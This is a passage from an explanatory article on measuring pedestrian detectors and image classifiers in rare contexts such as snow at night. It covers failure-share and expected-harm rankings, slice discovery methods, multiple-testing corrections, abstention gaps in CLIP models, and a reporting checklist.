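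As with the earlier correction, a poor simulator doesn't bias the estimate if the filmed scenes and the additional simulated ones represent the same population. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states this condition for the general method. If the company films only light snow but also simulates blizzards, it is again assuming that the error measured in one condition applies to another.

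How much the simulator helps depends on whether it reproduces the result of each scene, and not just the average. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r-f)}{n}.$$

| How well real and simulated results agree in the 100 scenes | Standard error |
|---|---:|
| Real scenes alone, without the simulator | 3.0 points |
| They differ in 8 scenes | 2.8 points |
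| They differ in 1 scene | 1.0 points |
| They are unrelated | 3.6 points |

A simulator whose results match the real ones in 99 of 100 scenes makes the estimate as precise as about 840 real images would. One that disagrees in eight of 100 barely helps, and one whose results are unrelated to the real ones makes the estimate less precise. The company can avoid this loss of precision by multiplying all the simulated results by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen using the paired scenes so that a useless simulator gets a factor close to zero.

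*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this approach to robots that handle objects, with a small number of trials run both in reality and in simulation. Images generated from text are less suitable because they have no real counterpart. The company could generate an image from a written description of each filmed scene, but the pedestrian's exact position and size would probably change, and the two results would agree less often.

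Adding more simulated scenes also can't make up for a shortage of real ones. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) raises this as a general problem with correction methods, because simulated data grow quickly while real data remain scarce. In the example with eight disagreements, the standard error would still be about 2.8 points even with unlimited simulated scenes. Filming another 100 scenes would reduce it to 2 points.

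## Finding and weighing failures concentrated in rare contexts

After a company estimates how its detector performs in snow, sleet and other contexts, it still has to decide which to work on first. The context with the lowest detection rate may not cause the most failures or the most harm. The detector may also perform poorly in contexts that nobody thought to test.

### Three ways to rank contexts

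Worst-cell accuracy is 70% in the original example, for snow at night. It ignores how often a cell occurs. Failure share is the fraction of all failures that fall in a cell. If cell $k$ has frequency $f_k$ and failure rate $m_k$, its failure share is

$$\frac{f_k m_k}{\sum_j f_j m_j}.$$

The detector misses 1,030 pedestrians, 270 of them in snow at night. Snow at night accounts for 9% of the images and 26% of the misses.

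The expected harm from context $k$ is $f_k m_k v_k$, the product of its frequency, its failure rate and a severity $v_k$. Suppose the company counts a missed pedestrian as 1 unit of harm on a clear day and 2 on a clear night, when the driver is less likely to notice in time. It counts 3 units on a snowy day and 4 on a snowy night, because the car takes longer to stop in snow.

| Cell | Images | Miss rate | Pedestrians missed | Failure share | Harm, in units |
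|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear, day | 7,000 | 5% | 350 | 34.0% | 350 |
| Clear, night | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 38.8% | 800 |
| Snow, day | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.0% | 30 |
| Snow, night | 900 | 30% | 270 | 26.2% | 1,080 |

The order of the contexts differs by measure. Clear days have the lowest miss rate but the second-largest share of failures. Snow at night ranks first by miss rate and harm, but third by share of failures.

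Worst-cell accuracy is useful for setting a minimum. An engineer who wants to raise the overall detection rate would look at failure share instead, since halving the misses on clear nights would find 200 more people, compared with only 135 for halving the misses in snow at night. Expected harm is the best guide to spending a safety budget, but its ranking is only as reliable as the severity values, so the company should check whether other plausible values would change the ranking.

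The frequencies should come from the place where the detector will be used. Suppose the delivery company that drives 90% of the time by day meets snow in 10% of its encounters with pedestrians, both by day and at night. Per 10,000 encounters, the harm would be 405 units on clear days, 360 on clear nights, 270 in daytime snow and 120 in snow at night, so the worst cell would now contribute the least harm.

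A context can also have a large share of the failures without causing them. Snow accounts for 10% of the images but 280 of the 1,030 misses, or 27%. Most of the snow images were taken at night, so even if the detector did as well in snow as it does in clear weather at the same time of day, it would still miss 185 of those 280 people. Only the other 95 misses, 9% of the total, could be due to snow.

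Cells with few images need an upper limit on harm as well as an estimate. If 30 of the 10,000 images show children running into the road and the detector finds them all, the estimated harm is zero. But the true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%, and with a severity of 10 the harm would be about 28 units, nearly as much as in daytime snow.

### Subgroups hidden inside a label

All these measures require a list of contexts. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described how medical image models can fail on subgroups that no label records, a problem they called hidden stratification. Their best-known case is pneumothorax, or air around a lung. Many X-rays with this label show patients already treated with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see. A model can score well by recognizing the drain and still do badly on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

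Suppose 800 of 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain, and the model detects 90% of those but only 50% of the 200 without one. Its overall detection rate is 82%. An evaluator looking at that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem, and couldn't split the results by drain because the test set doesn't label drains.

Ordinary photographs have such subgroups too. In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to sort small pictures from CIFAR-100 into broad classes, without using the dataset's finer class labels. The network correctly classified 54.6% of the aquatic mammals, but only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales.

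Their method, DIM, looks for several such subgroups at once. It finds directions in the images' CLIP embeddings that correlate with the tested model's losses, scores and errors. It then assigns each held-out image to the direction it matches best and measures the model's accuracy in each group. On CIFAR-100, by the paper's measure of similarity, DIM's directions matched the true finer classes nearly twice as well as those from Domino, an earlier method.

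### Unusual images in annotated data

Another approach is to look for unusual images without considering whether the model fails on them. Madras and Zemel (2021) did this in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, using COCO-Stuff, an image dataset in which people have outlined both objects and surroundings such as grass and sky. For each of 171 classes, the task was to say whether a picture contained it.

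They used two definitions of context. In the first, something counts as a cue for an object if it usually appears with the object and takes up more of the picture. For a possible cue $C$ and an object $Y$, they computed

$$A(C,Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Area}(C)-\text{Area}(Y)\mid Y\text{ is present}\right]$$

and kept the cues for which this exceeded 0.05. Grass is a cue for cows, for example, and a dining table is one for bowls. A hard positive is an image of the object in which every cue is missing or small. A hard negative has a large cue but no object, such as a table laid with plates and no bowls.

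The second definition uses the gist of the scene. Madras and Zemel converted each picture's five captions into embeddings, averaged them, and compared the result with the average for training pictures that contain the object. A picture that contains the object but is far from this average is a hard positive, and a picture that is close to the average but doesn't contain the object is a hard negative.

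An object can be out of context under one definition but not the other. Cows standing on pavement are out of context under the first because there is no grass, but not under the second because the picture is still mainly about cows. In a picture of a giraffe with some cows on the grass behind it, the cows are out of context only under the second.

For nearly all 171 classes, a standard classifier had a higher average loss on the hard images than on the rest of the positives or negatives. Madras and Zemel built their benchmark, NOOCH, from the 12 classes with the largest gap between images that were hard by the first definition and all images. The benchmark is useful for comparing training methods, but its average gap would overstate how much unusual context matters for a typical class.

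The definition also affected how much a training method seemed to help. The method from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, which concentrates on the worst group, raised the AUC on hard images by 0.238 on Waterbirds. On NOOCH, it raised the AUC by 0.046 with the first definition and 0.023 with the second. The method used groups based on the label and its strongest cue, which describe Waterbirds completely but capture little of a scene's gist. A company could overestimate a remedy by testing it only on the contexts it was designed for.

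Madras and Zemel acknowledge that no computed rule will find every exception, and that some turn up only when people look at the images.

### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery starts from the model's failures. A slice is a describable subset of the images, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives the usual definition of an error slice. Its average loss must exceed the average over all images by more than a threshold $\epsilon$,

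$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid \text{slice}]>\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\epsilon,$$

and its images must be as alike as possible. Without the second condition, one could put all the failures in one group and learn nothing from it. The method also needs images from outside the training set, because a large network may make almost no errors on the images it learned from.

*Domino* (2022) clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and the model's results, then searches for text that describes each cluster. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried it on the CelebA classifier that often missed people in hats. The classifier failed on 62% of the 11,726 images in Domino's top slice, which contained 64% of all the failures. One of Domino's descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person," which doesn't help in deciding what to photograph next. Another method produced the more useful description "a photo of a person wearing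 a hat," but missed the combinations, such as women in hats, on which the classifier did worst.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to avoid vague descriptions by using models that first predict named concepts and then derive the label from them. It identifies the concepts that contribute most to the errors, clusters the misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts most responsible for it. The explanations are readable, but the method works only for models of this type. It also assumes that systematic errors start with the concepts, though the step from concepts to label could also be wrong.

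A discovered slice can be misleading even if its description fits. Suppose a method returns 60 images in which the detector missed 50 pedestrians, and most of them show umbrellas. The full test set has 400 images with umbrellas, and the detector missed 44 people in those, or 11%. That is close to the overall miss rate of 10.3%, so umbrellas aren't a weak context. The method just collected the umbrella images on which the detector had failed. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that this happens often, citing earlier work by Johnson and colleagues. The remedy is to write down the description, find every image that matches it, and measure the failure rate on all of them.

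*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) ran a check of this kind on hypotheses written by human users. The users looked at discovered slices and wrote hypotheses about where a model fails, and the researchers searched for images that matched each one. A hypothesis counted as correct if performance on the matching images was at least 20 points worse. Hypotheses based on Domino's slices were correct most often, followed by those based on slices from a method called PlaneSpot and then those from a simple baseline. The researchers left out hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching images, but even 15 is very few, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 10 points.

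To test whether umbrellas cause failures, *GH-ESD* (2025) would instead check whether the detector fails more often on images that more closely match "pedestrian with an umbrella." One version of the method keeps a hypothesis only if the rank correlation between how closely images match the description and the detector's error is at least 0.5 and statistically significant. Using a correlation avoids choosing a cutoff for what counts as an umbrella picture, but fog or darkness could still produce the correlation if people carry umbrellas mostly in bad weather.

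### Searching combinations of attributes

Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid the problem of describing clusters by starting with a list of attributes that safety experts care about. CLIP tags each pedestrian with them, and a program called SliceLine then examines the attributes alone and in pairs. Each slice $S$ of the dataset $D$ gets the score

$$0.95\,\frac{m_S-m_D}{m_D}-0.05\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|},$$

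where $m$ is the failure rate and the bars denote the number of images. The first part rewards a high failure rate, and the second penalizes small slices. In the snow example, snow at night scores 1.31, all snow 1.18, all night images 1.06, and clear nights 0.69.

The penalty is a serious drawback for rare contexts. Daytime snow, which makes up 1% of the images, would need a miss rate of about 68% to get a positive score. The default settings also exclude any slice smaller than 1% of the dataset. These settings are sensible for finding the weaknesses that affect the most images, but a company looking for dangerous rare contexts would have to change them.

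The researchers run the search twice, once with the measured failure rates and once with rates corrected for tagging errors, and merge the two lists. They tested this on 200,000 artificial cases with nine yes-or-no attributes, which form 162 slices. Every version found the planted weaknesses when the tags were good. With bad tags, the uncorrected search missed most of the planted weaknesses, while the merged list recovered most but also included more false ones. On CelebA, the merged list's top seven slices included the six worst according to hand-made labels, all involving hats.

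#### Results on pedestrian models

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to three models. They counted a pedestrian as a failure if the model's output overlapped too little with the true outline or box. The table shows the slice with the highest corrected failure rate for each model.

| Model and images | Overall failure rate | Weakest slice | Pedestrians | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
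| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | Occluded, not blurry | 319 | 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

These results deserve a good deal of caution. All five of the top slices for BDD100K include "not blurry," and it would be odd if a detector did worse on sharp images of people. The correction for this tag divides by only 0.19, so it would turn measured failure rates of 7% among the "not blurry" pedestrians and 5% among the others into a corrected rate of 12.5%. The divisor is based on so few hand checks that its 95% interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.36.

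In Cityscapes, the top five slices all involve dark skin. This could be an important failing, but only 55% of the people tagged as having dark skin actually had it. Pedestrians in shadow may be both harder to segment and more likely to get this tag, and the correction doesn't account for that. Someone should check the tags of all 997 pedestrians in the largest of these slices by hand before drawing a conclusion about skin color.

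The 100% in the last row is probably capped, because the reported rise of 46 points over an overall rate of 64.4% implies a failure rate of 110%. For pairs of attributes, the correction divides by the product of the two divisors, here 0.39 × 0.45, so it magnifies errors nearly sixfold.

The search also ranks slices without adjusting for confounders. Occlusion, light or distance could explain why performance is poor on some slices, as darkness explains much of the raw gap for snow. Gannamaneni and colleagues mention this problem and suggest analyzing the causes afterwards. They argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it, which is reasonable when choosing slices to investigate but not when reporting a failure rate.

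### Searching and measuring on the same images

The BDD100K attributes form 202 slices before the size limit: 22 single slices and 180 pairs. The researchers searched these slices and measured their failure rates on the same images. With so many slices, some will look weak by chance.

Suppose a company examines 200 separate slices of 30 images each, and the true accuracy is 90% in every one. The probability that a slice has seven or more failures, which means an accuracy of 77% or less, is

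$$\sum_{k=7}^{30}\binom{30}{k}0.1^k\,0.9^{30-k}=2.6\%.$$

About five of the 200 slices will therefore score 77% or less, and the worst will typically score 73% or less. The company might spend months collecting images to fix the worst slice, even though the model would average 90% on 30 new images of the same kind.

#### Search on one part, confirm on another

The remedy is to divide the images into two parts before the search. The company looks for weak slices in one part, writes down a description of each, and measures the failure rate on all matching images in the other part. It reports only this second rate, because choosing slices for their failures biases the first rate upward. Frames from one drive must stay in the same part, or the same missed pedestrian could appear in both and make a chance failure look like a real weakness.

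If the company tests several slices in the second part, it also has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of a false alarm by that number. With ten slices and an overall limit of 5%, the limit for each slice is 0.5%. A slice with 30 new images and a normal accuracy of 90% would then need at least nine failures, because the chance of seeing that many when nothing is wrong is below 0.5%. If the company hadn't divided the data, it would have to correct for all 200 slices, and the same slice would need at least 11 failures.

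The limit of nine failures still misses many real weaknesses. It would catch a slice with a true accuracy of 60% about 91% of the time, but a slice with an accuracy of 80% only 13% of the time. Splitting the data between search and confirmation makes this worse for rare contexts, because a slice with 30 images has only about 15 left for confirmation. It may be better to search all the existing images and then film new ones for the few slices on the shortlist.

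The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices that the company flags, which is often enough when deciding what to investigate. The company sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and flags that slice and all those before it. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares both procedures with alpha-investing, which tests the most promising slices first. It starts with a budget of allowed error, spends some on every test, and earns some back with each discovery.

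Statistical significance is a poor way to rank slices, however. A slice of 1,000 images with an accuracy of 87% is more significant than one of 30 images with an accuracy of 73%, because its shortfall of 3 points is less likely to be chance. *FreaAI* (2021), which describes a tool for finding weak slices in tables of data, presents this preference for large slices as an advantage, but for rare contexts the preference has the same drawback as SliceLine's size penalty. The company should use significance to decide which weaknesses are real, and miss rate or expected harm to decide which matter most.

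If the company keeps adjusting its descriptions until one passes on the confirmation set, it is searching that set too and needs new images to confirm the result.

### Models that decline to answer

Some models can abstain when they aren't confident and leave the decision to a person. This can hide a weak context, because abstentions don't count as errors. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured how unevenly abstentions fall across backgrounds. They used frozen vision-language models, which they didn't train further. The three main models were two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, which is similar but trained with a different method.

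On Waterbirds, each model chose among species names, which were then grouped into land birds and water birds. The confidence score was the margin, the difference between the model's scores for its first and second choices. With a single threshold, set on separate images, the model answered about 80% of the time. The coverage gap is the share of all images that the model answers minus the share it answers in the group where it answers least often.

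With the margin, the gaps were 13.3, 22.0 and 15.6 points. Overall, SigLIP gave answers for 80.5% of the images, and only 1.5% of those answers were wrong. But in one of the four groups, it answered for only 65% of the images.

A bigger version of OpenAI's CLIP had the largest coverage gap, 31.8 points. It classified 95.0% of all images correctly when it had to answer every time, but with the option to abstain, it answered only about 48% of the images in one group. Overall coverage can easily hide such a gap because each of the two smaller groups has only 642 of the 5,794 test images, or 11%. If a model answers 48% of the images in one of these groups and 84% of the rest, its overall coverage is still 80%.

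The error rate for a group can mislead in the same way. If a model answers 48% of a group's images and gets 90% of those right, its accuracy looks like 90%, but users get a correct answer for only 43% of the images. Developers should therefore report the share of images in each context that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered. They should also give unanswered images their own severity when calculating expected harm, since handing control to a driver at short notice is also risky.

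#### Why the gap arises

The margin partly measures whether the bird matches its background. Sahoo and colleagues made 23,176 composite pictures by placing the same birds in front of different backgrounds. In the main test, switching the background between land and water changed the margin 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. They warn that artifacts in the composites limit causal conclusions.

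They also tried using the model's highest score alone, without subtracting the second. On Waterbirds, this reduced the gaps to 4.2, 4.0 and 6.2 points, but raised the overall error rate among the answers by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which has 60 kinds of objects in six contexts, the same change barely narrowed the gap for one model and not at all for another, at least compared with what it did on Waterbirds:

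| Model, NICO++ | Gap with the margin | Change in the gap | Change in the worst context's error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 points | +0.3 | +5.4 |
| LAION CLIP | 7.3 points | −2.6 | +6.6 |
| SigLIP | 9.6 points | −4.3 | +6.6 |

A smaller gap does not by itself show that a score is better, because a model that abstained at random would have no gap. Sahoo and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into the margin and checked whether a new score did better than this noisy margin. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, the highest score did no better.

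Using a bigger model didn't reliably narrow the gap. On Waterbirds, the gap grew with model size from 13.3 to 31.8 points for OpenAI's CLIP, but shrank from 22.0 to 9.1 points for the version trained on LAION. These encoders are from 2021 to 2023, so the study is a good reason to check newer models for uneven abstention, but it doesn't measure their gaps.

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) predicted failures of CLIP and SigLIP from the models' internal features instead of their confidence. For one version of CLIP, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.939 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.814 on ImageNet. Such a predictor could help decide when a model should abstain, but the AUC for a whole dataset can hide a weak context just as overall accuracy can. Most of the unusual images in these tests were ones the researchers had deliberately blurred, distorted or attacked,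 so a developer would still have to test the predictor on images of real snow.

### What a report should contain

To use a figure for a rare context, a reader needs to know which population it describes and how much evidence supports it. The table lists what to report, with entries for the snow example based on the earlier assumption that the 100 daytime snow images come from ten drives.

| What to report | Entry for the snow example |
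|---|---|
| The context, and how people or models labeled it | Falling or lying snow, labeled by hand; for a tagger, also its precision and recall |
| The target mix and where it comes from | 71% day and 29% night, from the whole test set |
| Images in each cell, and how many are independent | 100 by day from ten drives, 900 at night |
| Raw rate | 72.0% |
| Standardised rate, with an interval | 84.2% (76–92%, allowing for related images) |
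| Lowest cell | 70%, snow at night |
| Failure share | 26% of misses in snow at night |
| Expected harm, with the severities | 48% of harm in snow at night, with severities of 1 to 4 |
| Unanswered images in each cell | None, because the detector always gives a result |
| How the company found the context | Listed before testing; after a search, also the number of slices examined and the result on new images |
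| Missing combinations, and any assumptions used to fill them | No images from sandstorms, so no figure for them |
| Edited or generated images | None; otherwise reported separately |

The severities and the target mix belong next to the results because other users will want to substitute their own. Users who also have the rate and count for each cell can then recompute the results without access to the images.

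The company should fill in the table again for each new version of the detector, because retraining can move the failures into a cell where they do more harm.
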